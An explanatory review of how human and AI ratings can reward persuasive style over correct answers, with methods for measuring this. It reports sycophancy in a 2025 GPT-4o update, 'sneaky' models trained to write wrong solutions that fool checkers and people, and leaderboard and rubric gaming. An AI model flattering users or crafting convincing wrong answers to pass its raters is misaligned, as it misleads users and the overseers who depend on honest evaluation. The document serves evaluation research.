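Ratings reward many qualities at once, so researchers sometimes train for just one. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer. They took real conversations, had the AI replies rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content, and trained the models to imitate the rewrites. The training used no ratings or rewards, so the study tests whether a change of style can affect correctness, which is only one part of what RLHF might do.

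Warm models made more errors on all four sets of questions, with an estimated overall increase of 7.43 percentage points. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which is more than the average for any of the four sets. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points.

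Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. When they trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13. Warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the estimated effect to 6.99 points. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, apart from one small model on general knowledge. A developer who relied on those tests would probably have missed the problem.

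The experiment provides no evidence that warmth does more harm on harder questions. Errors rose most, relative to the original error rate, on questions that were easier for the models. Ibrahim and colleagues say the features that make a task vulnerable are still unknown. They had people confirm that the new answers seemed warmer, but did not test whether people were more likely to believe the wrong answers.

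### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had become too eager to please, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that this reward and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had blamed the flattery on too much focus on short-term feedback.

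Before the release, automatic tests gave generally good results, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It gave more weight to the positive signals from users and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

In this case, ratings improved while behaviour got worse, at least in OpenAI's judgement. It is weaker evidence about correctness, because OpenAI published no accuracy figures and had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. The ratings also came from users during their own conversations. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on such ratings has misled people in deployed systems, but they distinguish it from training on the judgements of people paid to check answers.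 Paid raters can have instructions, time and a source text, while users who want reassurance may rate an answer highly because it reassures them.

### Training for correctness alone

If ratings are the problem, a developer could reward only correct answers. Wen and colleagues tried this on 160 of their questions in each task. Correctness rose, and people approved wrong answers much less often than after training on the flawed rewards. But on the reading task, the reward depended only on the chosen option, so training did not improve the explanations, which raters found unconvincing, and they often chose "unsure". On the programming task, raters became more confident and their confidence matched the results better, so training for correctness did not make those programs harder to judge.

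In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on school mathematics problems. When they rewarded the models only for correct final answers, the solutions became harder to follow, and people checking them with little time made nearly twice as many mistakes.

The team's remedy used a second, smaller model as a checker. One version of the main model learned to write correct solutions that the checker would accept, and a "sneaky" version learned to write wrong ones that it would accept. The checker trained on both. As training went on, people got better at judging the correct solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. Wrong solutions written to fool the checker therefore misled people too, even though no person had rated them during training. Unlike the models in Wen and colleagues' experiment, the sneaky version was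 rewarded for being wrong.

DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero, a reasoning model from January 2025, for correct answers and for following a set format, but the model's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, even though this slightly reduced accuracy. A chatbot that hides its reasoning can therefore show users a tidy answer, while anyone checking how the model reached it has to read something much messier.

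## Which measurements show that quality looks better while getting worse?

A new model may get higher ratings than an old one because its answers are better, or because people accept more of its wrong answers. A developer can find out which if she has ground truth for at least a sample of the tasks. At each level of difficulty, she can compare how often people approve the answers with how often the answers are right.

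### Separate scores and fixed difficulty bins

The developer first sorts the tasks into difficulty bins and writes down the cut-offs. She bases the cut-offs on something other than the two models she is testing, such as the share of people who fail each task. If she set them after seeing the results, she could choose the ones that made the trend look strongest.

Both models then answer every task. One group of raters scores how well each answer reads. Another group, or a program, checks each answer against the ground truth without seeing the fluency scores. The two groups should be different people, because a rater who gives both scores may let one general impression affect both, as Hosking and colleagues suspected their crowdworkers did. A third group approves or rejects each answer as ordinary users would. None of the raters knows which model wrote which answer.

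For each bin, the developer reports approval, accuracy and the false-positive rate. One formula connects them:

approval = accuracy × share of right answers accepted + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

Approval can therefore rise while accuracy falls, if the false-positive rate rises enough. Refusals need to be counted separately from wrong answers because people seldom mistake a refusal for a right answer. Counting them as wrong would make the false-positive rate misleadingly low for a model that often refuses.

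### An example with 400 tasks

The following figures are invented. On 200 hard tasks, the old model answers 80 correctly and the new one answers 70. Raters accept 90% of the right answers from both models. They accept 40% of the old model's 120 wrong answers and 60% of the new model's 130.

Raters approve 120 of the old model's 200 answers (60%), of which 72 are correct and 48 are wrong. They approve 141 of the new model's 200 answers (70.5%), of which 63 are correct and 78 are wrong. Approval rises even though accuracy falls from 40% to 35%, and the share of approved answers that are wrong rises from 40% to 55%. If raters still accepted only 40% of wrong answers, approval would fall to 57.5%.

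We now add 200 easy tasks. The old model gets 170 of them right and the new one gets 180. Raters again accept 90% of right answers, and they accept 20% of wrong answers from either model.

| Tasks | Accuracy, old and new | Approval, old and new | False-positive rate, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 40% and 35% | 60% and 70.5% | 40% and 60% |
| Easy | 85% and 90% | 79.5% and 83% | 20% and 20% |
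| All | 62.5% and 62.5% | 69.8% and 76.8% | 36% and 54.7% |

A developer who looked only at overall accuracy and approval would see that the models were equally accurate and that the new one had higher approval, so she would probably release it. She could tell from the overall false-positive rate that something was wrong, but not on which tasks. Raters accepted fewer wrong answers from the new model on easy tasks (4, down from 6) but more on hard ones (78, up from 48). The new model might still suit a company whose customers ask only easy questions.

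If checking every answer is impractical, the developer can collect approvals for all the answers, then check separate random samples of the approved and rejected ones in each bin. For the new model on hard tasks, she should find that about 44.7% of approved answers and 11.9% of rejected ones are right. Weighting these by the shares of answers approved and rejected gives an accuracy of 0.705 × 0.447 + 0.295 × 0.119 = 0.35. If she checked only approved answers, she would overestimate accuracy and couldn't calculate the false-positive rate.

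For each bin, she can also calculate the chance that raters score a right answer above a wrong one, as Steyvers and colleagues did, with ties counting as half. In the example, that chance is 85% for both models on easy tasks, but on hard tasks it falls from 75% for the old model to 65% for the new one.

Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, calculated this statistic for 12 language models' ratings of their own answers, separately for standard and hard tasks. A model's rating of its effort or ability usually predicted errors better than its stated confidence. The advantage of the best rating over confidence differed between the two sets of tasks, which an average over both would have hidden. For commercial models, it was smaller on hard tasks (6.7 percentage points, against 10.1 on standard tasks), while for open models it was slightly larger (8.9 against 8.4).

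The same layout would work for fluency scores. But the standard tasks all came from the BIG-Bench collection and the hard ones from newer benchmarks, so the tasks differed in format and content as well as difficulty. A cleaner test would use easy and hard versions of the same kind of task.

### How many tasks and raters are enough?

Two hundred hard tasks are enough to show that the false-positive rate and approval rose in the example, but not that accuracy fell. If we treat the two models' results as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 8 to 32 percentage points for the rise in the false-positive rate and about 1 to 20 points for the rise in approval. For the change in accuracy, the interval runs from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 4.

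She would need nearly 1,500 hard tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point fall if the two models answered different tasks. She needs fewer if both answer the same tasks, because she can ignore the tasks that both get right or both get wrong. Suppose that, of the 200 hard tasks, only the old model gets 20 right and only the new model gets another 10 right. At those rates, about 470 tasks would be enough.

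Some raters are also more lenient than others. Suppose five raters each judge 26 of the new model's 130 wrong answers, and differences in leniency account for a tenth of the variation in their verdicts. The usual correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (26 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.5, so the 130 answers carry about as much information as 37 independent ones. Adding raters would help more than giving each rater more answers.

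Each rater should judge answers from both models, so that leniency affects both equally. But no rater should see two answers to the same question, because a right answer could expose the error in a wrong one.

### A regression that separates the three patterns

A regression can test whether fluency and correctness change differently as tasks get harder. Each answer contributes two scores out of 100, one for fluency and one for correctness (0 if it is wrong and 100 if it is right):

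score = a + b × difficulty + c × type + d × difficulty × type + task effect + rater effect + error

Difficulty is 0 for easy tasks and 1 for hard ones, and type is 0 for correctness and 1 for fluency. From easy to hard tasks, correctness changes by b and fluency by b + d, so the interaction coefficient, d, is the change in the gap (fluency minus correctness). The task effect allows for both scores coming from the same task, and the rater effect allows for strict and lenient raters. The table gives the coefficients for the invented scores that introduced the three patterns.

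| Pattern | b | d | b + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant gap | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| Flat fluency, falling correctness | −40 | 40 | 0 |
| Rising fluency, falling usefulness | −40 | 47 | 7 |

A positive d shows that the gap widens, but not whether fluency rises, stays flat or falls. The developer has to test b + d to find that out. If b + d is negative while d is positive, the writing gets worse on hard tasks, but more slowly than the content does. To test the last pattern fully, she would replace the correctness score with a score for actionable usefulness.

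The size of d depends on the scales. If she doubled the length of the fluency scale, a constant gap would appear to change, but b and b + d would keep their signs, so the test for rising fluency doesn't depend on how many points a scale has. To support flat fluency, the whole confidence interval for b + d should fall within a margin that she chose in advance, such as 3 points either way. A result that doesn't differ significantly from zero isn't enough, because there could just have been too few tasks.

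The same regression works with approval in place of fluency. For the new model in the example, accuracy falls by 55 points from easy to hard tasks and approval falls by 12.5, so b is −55, d is 42.5 and b + d is −12.5. Approval of the hard answers rises from the older model to the new one, but approval doesn't rise with difficulty for either model.

The developer tests that change by adding the model and its interactions with difficulty and type to the regression. On hard tasks, approval rises by 10.5 points and accuracy falls by 5, so the gap between them grows by 15.5 points. On easy tasks, the gap shrinks by 1.5 points. The coefficient for the three-way interaction is the difference between those two changes, 17 points, so the extra approval without extra accuracy is concentrated on hard tasks.

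### Rewriting answers in the same style

These figures show that raters accept more wrong answers, but not why. The new model's style may be more persuasive, or its errors may be harder to spot, like those in the tangled programs that Wen and colleagues studied. Style-matched rewriting can distinguish between these explanations. The developer has all the answers rewritten in the same length, format and tone, checks that the rewriting hasn't changed which answers are correct, and gives them to new raters. If the 20-point difference in the false-positive rate mostly disappears, style was the main cause.

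*RealMath-Eval* (2026) used rewriting to find out why AI judges misgraded real students' mathematics. The researchers took 72 solutions that a judge had misgraded by at least two points and had them rewritten in a standard format with the same logic. The judge was still wrong by at least two points on 88.9% of them, so untidy presentation was not the main problem. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that style mattered more in AI judges' preference for their own answers. Rewriting both models' answers in one shared style reduced this preference but did not eliminate it.

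Language models can easily change a text more than they should when they rewrite it. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), models shifted 13 markers of style in personal stories about as much when told only to rewrite the stories as when told to improve them. Telling the models to keep the writer's voice reduced the average shift by about a third.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, show how the side effects of rewriting a text can make a reward model look biased when it isn't. They tested whether opening a film review with a vowel affected its score, which it shouldn't, and added typing errors to the reviews that opened with one. One of these reviews scored −7.6. After GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it scored −5.6. Comparing the two scores suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typing errors.

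The solution is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o rewrote the corrected review so that it began with a vowel again, and the score remained −5.6. Neither rewrite had typing errors, so comparing their scores gives the correct effect of zero. The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of unintended changes in both directions, and that these changes affect the score equally whether or not the text has the feature being tested.

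Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models and found a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers had suggested. They conclude that length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. RM-Bench compares original answers with single rewrites, so its results could also include some side effects of rewriting, though GPT-4o wrote most of the originals as well as the rewrites. A developer comparing two models should rewrite both sets of answers, so that no rewritten answer is compared with an untouched one.

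*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) matched replies more strictly. GPT-4.1 wrote pairs of replies in a model's usual style that differed only in the answer, and left out anything that would reveal which answer the model had chosen. This removes nearly every difference in style, but it also removes the reasoning, so the pairs can't be used to test whether a bad explanation is convincing.

### Does a judge that ignores style notice substance?

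A judge that is unaffected by style may also be unaffected by substance, so Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) measured sensitivity to both in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*. They took 600 research ideas from conference papers and had DeepSeek-V3 write variants of each, for a total of 15 versions per idea. Some variants changed only the style, for example by adding a grand vision or more confident claims. Others removed the supporting substance, introduced a logical flaw or added real information.

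Ji and colleagues measured how much a judge's score changed when only the style changed, how often the judge preferred the version with more substance, and how often it preferred a strong version in plain language to a weak one in persuasive language. The table shows averages for four general-purpose AI judges.

| Method | Score change from style | Preferred more substance | Preferred plain and strong to persuasive and weak |
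|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 0.566 | 50.4% | 55.4% |
| Prompt to consider style | 0.581 | 55.1% | 57.1% |
| Style warnings from a large model | 0.999 | not given | 85.3% |
| Style warnings from a trained model | 0.501 | 75.9% | 89.9% |

Ties count as failures in the two percentages, so 50% isn't the score for guessing. The first measure ignores whether a score went up or down, so random variation in a judge's scores also increases it.

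Warnings from a large model made the judges much better at rejecting persuasive weak ideas, but also much more sensitive to style. Ji and colleagues suggest that the judges overcorrected. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, failed in the opposite way. When it had a fixed set of background papers, it gave nearly everything the same score, so style changed its scores by only 0.078, but it never preferred the version with more substance.

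Human annotators checked a sample of the rewrites and found that 93.1% kept the original substance. For the version with the most hype, 87.5% did, so about one in eight of those rewrites changed the content as well as the style.

### How rankings adjust for length and style

Public rankings use regression to estimate how people would have voted if the answers had been equally long or similarly formatted. Rewriting every answer instead isn't practical because new votes arrive constantly.

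AlpacaEval gives models 805 instructions and has an AI judge compare each answer with one from a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, predict the judge's choice with

probability that the model wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(M + L + I))

M is the general difference in strength between the model and the baseline, and I adjusts for how difficult the instruction is. The length term is

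L = φ × tanh(length difference ÷ its standard deviation)

The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the judge. The tanh function levels off towards 1, so each extra paragraph matters less than the one before. The adjusted win rate is calculated with L set to zero. For example, if M + I = 0, φ = 0.8 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, L is about 0.61. The model has a 65% chance of winning before the adjustment and 50% after.

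Dubois and colleagues tested the adjustment by asking GPT-4 Turbo for concise or detailed answers and comparing them with its standard answers. Before the adjustment, the win rate was 22.9% for concise answers and 64.3% for detailed ones. Afterwards, it was 41.9% and 51.6%. The ranking's correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Those voters may also favour certain styles, so a closer match with their votes doesn't prove that the adjusted ranking reflects correctness better.

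Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, uses a similar method for human votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B + style effects))

The style effects cover length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The method divides the difference in length by the two answers' combined length, so a 20-token difference counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment for style, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first on hard prompts.

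Arena now publishes rankings with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search ranking went back to the ordinary formula by default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats. It also began correcting for a preference for the answer on the left and for the advantage models had when a model from the same company had written the earlier replies.

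Arena also has a separate ranking for expert prompts, the 5.5% that require the deepest and most specific reasoning. This comes close to holding difficulty constant, but the votes aren't checked against known correct answers. Adjusting for style shows how much voters' choices varied with the style features in the formula, but not whether voters accepted wrong answers.

### What the adjustments miss, and what they remove by mistake

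A regression can adjust only for the features included in it. In Arena's *Sentiment Control*, adding emoji and tone to the regression lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7's. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said the Llama entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer, and Arena then changed its rules.

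The length adjustment also doesn't fully remove the effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) changed only the target length given to a model, and the model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate varied between 23% and 29%. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a length that suits one question can be too short for another.

Developers can exploit the length adjustment. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters unless they were good and about as long as the baseline's. Nearly every loss then came with a very short answer, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted many wins at equal length. The adjustment raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalizing large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%. Averaging the win rates for longer and shorter answers was even easier to exploit, because one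 of the groups could contain very few answers.

Adjusting a ranking for features such as length can also remove credit for real quality. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Users tended to prefer the slower answer. Versions of Claude that reasoned before answering beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts, but adjusting for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. If the extra time improved its answers to hard questions, the adjustment removed part of that improvement as if it were bias.

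Adjusting scores for length and formatting can also hide real differences in usefulness. Li and colleagues acknowledge that worked reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. A patient may follow numbered steps more easily than the same steps in a paragraph, so removing the effect of lists would remove some actionable usefulness from the score. Developers should therefore report results with and without the adjustment, and test usefulness on the answers as users will see them.

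### Mistakes that hide or create the pattern

Defining hard tasks as those a model failed can reverse the result. In the example with 400 tasks, the old model gets 150 wrong. Suppose the developer relabels those 150 as hard and the other 250 as easy. Among the tasks originally labeled hard, only the old model is right on 20 and only the new model is right on 10. Among those originally labeled easy, these numbers are reversed. The new model is therefore right on 30 of the 150 tasks the old model got wrong and 220 of the 250 it got right. Under the new labels, it appears to improve from 0% to 20% on hard tasks and fall from 100% to 88% on easy ones, although it actually got worse on the original hard tasks and better on the original easy ones. Any new model that sometimes succeeds where the old one failed would show the same false improvement.

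One of Arena's scores for AI agents had a similar problem until September 2026. The score measured whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Arena explains that a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, while one that was right the first time earned no credit. The new version judges every turn it can.

The false-positive rate can also change just because a model makes different mistakes, so the developer should compare the two models' rates on questions both got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did. The example has 110 such hard tasks.

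A ceiling on fluency scores would push b + d towards zero, and reporting the share of maximum scores in each bin would reveal it. Asking raters which of two answers reads better can still distinguish two models on the same task, but it doesn't show whether answers to hard tasks read better than answers to easy ones.

Rubrics that give points for length can make scores rise, as may have happened with the Skill Automation Feasibility Index. A simple way to test a rubric is to submit text with no useful content. In *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Shbita (2026) submitted the same meaningless string of letters for every task in IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark. The string scored 17.55, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, an early language model, because it happened to satisfy some of the formatting rules. A developer could also submit a long, well-organised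 answer to a different question and see how many points it earns.

A score that combines several qualities can hide an improvement or a decline in one of them. Zhou and Shbita changed the prompts for two small models that turned written descriptions into diagrams. The models' logic scores rose from 67.71 to 80.58 and from 58.90 to 73.90, but the combined score fell, perhaps because the diagrams became less complete. A developer who saw only the combined score would have rejected the new prompts, even though they made the diagrams more logical.

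## How can usefulness be checked when raters do not know the right answer?

All of these measurements need correct answers for at least some of the tasks. A developer may not have them for advice on an unusual illness or a theorem nobody has proved, and getting them may cost far more than asking people to rate an answer. She can still test her raters on other answers whose faults she knows, or find a check that doesn't need a reference answer.

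### Planting errors and counting how many get through

A developer can mix sound answers with flawed ones, without telling evaluators which are which, and measure the share of flawed answers they accept. This is their false-positive rate on that kind of task. The developer should also ask them to identify the error, because an evaluator can reject a flawed answer for the wrong reason.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets for this purpose, on subjects including medicine, law, programming and the invented language Lojban. For some problems, GPT-4 inserted an error into a correct solution and people checked the result. For graduate-level science questions, experts revised most of the flawed solutions to make them convincing to a non-expert, even one with time to search the internet.

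The errors in the medical set were GPT-4's own. Recchia and colleagues chose 319 exam questions so that GPT-4 got 80% of them wrong, then had two doctors assess each answer without seeing the answer key. The doctors could search the web and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. A single doctor accepted about 56% of the 160 wrong answers to questions that the researchers considered reliable. For 125 wrong answers, the researchers compared the doctor's account of the error with another expert's, and the two matched only 34% of the time.

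These were unusually hard cases, so the rates don't show how often doctors miss errors in ordinary chatbot answers. The answer key may also have been wrong on some questions. Neither doctor chose the key's answer on 97 of the 319 questions, perhaps because the exam was American and most of the doctors had trained in Britain. Recchia and colleagues left those 97 out.

Warning the raters may change the result. For the last 170 questions, Recchia and colleagues told the doctors that the model got only 20% of the set right. The doctor who assessed every question agreed with the model 69% of the time before the warning and 58% after it. The agreement rate of the other doctors, who shared the second assessment, hardly changed. A developer who tells raters to expect planted errors may therefore measure a lower false-positive rate than she would see in normal use.

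Errors in an explanation are especially hard to find when its conclusion is right. In one programming task, GPT-4 had correctly judged whether a program was right but had given faulty reasons. Programmers' descriptions of the fault matched the recorded one 26% of the time, and the best AI model's did 24% of the time. Some of GPT-4's explanations may have had several faults, so a programmer whose description didn't match may still have found a real one.

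### Judging one kind of error at a time

An evaluator who can't judge a whole solution may still spot a particular kind of mistake. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, used this idea for IneqMath, a benchmark of 200 olympiad-level problems about inequalities. One AI judge compares the final answer with the correct one. Four others look for flaws in the reasoning without needing the correct answer.

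The "toy case" judge looks for general claims that rest on a few examples. In one solution, a model tried two sets of values, got 1 and 2, and concluded that the expression could never be less than 1. The second judge looks for missing steps, and the third for rounded numbers where the proof needs exact ones. The fourth turns the arithmetic into Python code and runs it.

When Sheng and colleagues asked one AI judge to assess everything at once, it agreed poorly with human labels on 80 solutions. The five specialised judges had an average F1 score of 0.93. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of solutions the judge passed that were sound) and recall (the share of sound solutions that it passed). A perfect judge scores 1.

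| Judge | F1 score | Flawed solutions it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 1.00 | none |
| Toy cases | 0.91 | 6 of 42 |
| Missing steps | 0.96 | 2 of 40 |
| Rounded numbers | 0.96 | 2 of 39 |
| Arithmetic | 0.80 | 22 of 32 |

The last column is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall. It assumes that Sheng and colleagues counted sound solutions as the positive cases, which fits how rarely the arithmetic judge objected in the main test. If so, that judge passed 69% of the unsound solutions (its false-positive rate) despite an F1 score of 0.80. F1 is a poor guide to leniency when most of the solutions are sound. When Sheng and colleagues tried o3-mini in the same role, it passed every solution and still scored 0.74.

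Splitting the judgment also didn't remove the need for a capable judge. The score for finding missing steps ranged from 0.50 with GPT-4o mini to 0.96 with o4-mini. Sheng and colleagues chose the model for each role using the same solutions they reported scores on, so the judges would probably do somewhat worse on new solutions.

Grok 3 mini gave the right final answer to 71.5% of the benchmark's problems, but only 6.0% of its solutions passed all five judges. Some of the judges' rules are strict. For example, a solution that uses a rounded number in a calculation fails even if the rounding does no harm. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

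A single overall judge can work well in other settings. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) compared an AI judge with human labels on 240 answers and found close agreement. When they disagreed, the judge was usually too strict. It sometimes rejected a proof for using an unfamiliar theorem, even when the model had used the theorem correctly.

Specialised judges suit tasks where people know the usual mistakes. If a developer trained a model on the judges' verdicts, the model could learn to avoid the four listed flaws and make others. Checking each step also doesn't show whether the whole answer is useful. For example, every sentence in a treatment plan could be true while the plan omits a test the patient needs.

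### Letting the result decide

Some answers can be tested in use. A developer can run a program, carry out a plan or ask whether the person who received some advice acted on it. Running a test suite may take minutes, while carrying out a single research idea took weeks of work in the study by Si and colleagues.

Even a working program may not be what its users need. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared automatic tests with the judgment of software maintainers in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems reported in open-source projects. An AI agent proposes a code change, called a patch, and the problem counts as solved if the patch passes the tests.

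METR had four maintainers of three projects review 296 AI-written patches and decide whether they would accept each one. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a patch. They also reviewed 47 patches by people that the projects had accepted years earlier, and they accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the AI's acceptance rates by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%.

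After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test score, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the reported problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests while failing at their main purpose.

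METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, since the agents had only one attempt and a human programmer would normally revise a patch after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later ones may do better. METR found weak evidence that test scores were rising faster than acceptance rates, but the difference was no longer significant when it included only models that were the best available when they came out.

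The maintainers' verdicts are also ratings, but they come from people who know the code well and would have to maintain the patch. Use is a less reliable check of an answer when the person using it can't tell good advice from bad. A patient may follow a chatbot's wrong advice, so a model rewarded when people use its answers could learn to persuade them.

### Formal proof

In mathematics and some areas of software, a computer can check every step of an argument. The author writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program accepts each step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so elegant wording makes no difference. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that mathematicians want this because no researcher can personally verify every result she needs, so they tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust.

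On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof has 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

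Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Dozens of people in the communities compiled the proof without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the theorem stated in Mathlib, and several separately written programs accepted the proof.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland reports that he ran his own checks and found that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out a hidden extra assumption, which could make a false statement provable. An independent checker, nanoda, checked the entire proof in less than 28 minutes.

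None of these programs can tell whether a formal statement means what people intended. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a program sorts a list of names, but requires only that the output be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a computer will accept a proof that it does. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same names as the input. A model that writes both the statement and the proof could make this mistake, or learn to choose statements that are easy to prove.

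The Riemann hypothesis was well protected against this problem. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of it, part of the pair's work for Mathlib, more than a year before Alpöge released his proof. People only had to read that short statement and the definitions behind it, not 17 million lines.

Formal proof used to be hard to apply to ordinary written mathematics. In 2025, *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* described automatic translation into formal languages as brittle, and expert grading as accurate but slow and costly. AI can now write very large formal proofs, so formal proofs are becoming easier to produce. But a formal proof can be correct without explaining anything to a mathematician, and nobody knows how to write "this is good advice for this patient" as a theorem.

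### Rating a sample again with more resources

For most other tasks, the developer can take a random sample of answers that ordinary raters have already judged and have people with more time, better tools or more expertise judge them again. If the first raters were misled by how well the answers read, approval should fall. The drop is an estimate of how inflated the first ratings were.

Approval of previously accepted work can also fall simply because raters disagree. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of human patches that their projects had accepted before, even though METR had not asked for a stricter review. Some of the disagreement may come from the study's conditions, since the maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks and a request for even a small change counted as a rejection. If METR had given the maintainers twice as long, readers could easily have mistaken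 the extra time for the cause of all the rejections.

The developer therefore needs a comparison group. In an invented example, she randomly splits 200 approved answers to hard questions into two groups of 100. New raters judge the first group under the original conditions and approve 85. Other raters from the same pool judge the second group with an extra hour and access to the sources, and approve 60. About 15 of the 40 answers that lost approval in the second group would probably have lost it anyway, so the extra time and sources lowered approval by about 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 37.

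She then does the same with easy questions. If the extra resources lower approval by 4 points on easy questions and 25 points on hard ones, the original ratings were much too generous on the hard ones. To find out which resource mattered, she would have to vary one at a time, for example by giving the same kind of rater more time but no sources. She should also include answers that the first raters rejected, because an expert may find a clumsy answer useful.

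Giving raters more resources doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. The doctors in *FindTheFlaws* had the internet and about half an hour per question, and the researchers in *TASTE* often disagreed even after discussing the proposals. If an error fools both the original raters and those with more resources, approval won't fall, and the developer will wrongly conclude that the original ratings were sound.

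### AI critiques as an aid to raters

Raters can use AI critiques, which cost less than expert help. A model points out possible flaws in an answer, and the rater decides whether they are real. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and others in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they also saw a model's critiques. Anyone can check a critique of a summary against the original text, but Recchia and colleagues point out that recognising flaws in harder work may take expert knowledge, and a rater without it may be unable to tell a good critique from a bad one.

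They also tested five models as critics, though without human raters. The table shows how often each model accepted a flawed answer or rejected a correct one.

| Critic | Science: flawed accepted, correct rejected | Medicine: flawed accepted, correct rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% and 62% | 44% and 6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8% and 42% | 21% and 5% |
| GPT-4o | 25% and 34% | 52% and 2% |
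| Llama 3.3 70B | 32% and 46% | 76% and 0% |
| o3-mini | 4% and 45% | 22% and 0% |

All five models often rejected correct science answers but rarely rejected correct medical ones, so a developer who measured a critic's false alarm rate in only one subject could badly misjudge it in another. On the medical questions, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted fewer than half as many wrong answers as the single doctor. These models are now old, and newer critics are probably more accurate.

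False alarms are a bigger problem when most answers are correct. Half of the science answers in the test were flawed. If only 20 of 100 were flawed, o3-mini would reject about 19 of them, but it would also reject about 36 of the 80 correct answers, so nearly two thirds of its rejections would be wrong. Raters who trusted every rejection would discard many correct answers, while those who got used to ignoring rejections would miss the real errors.

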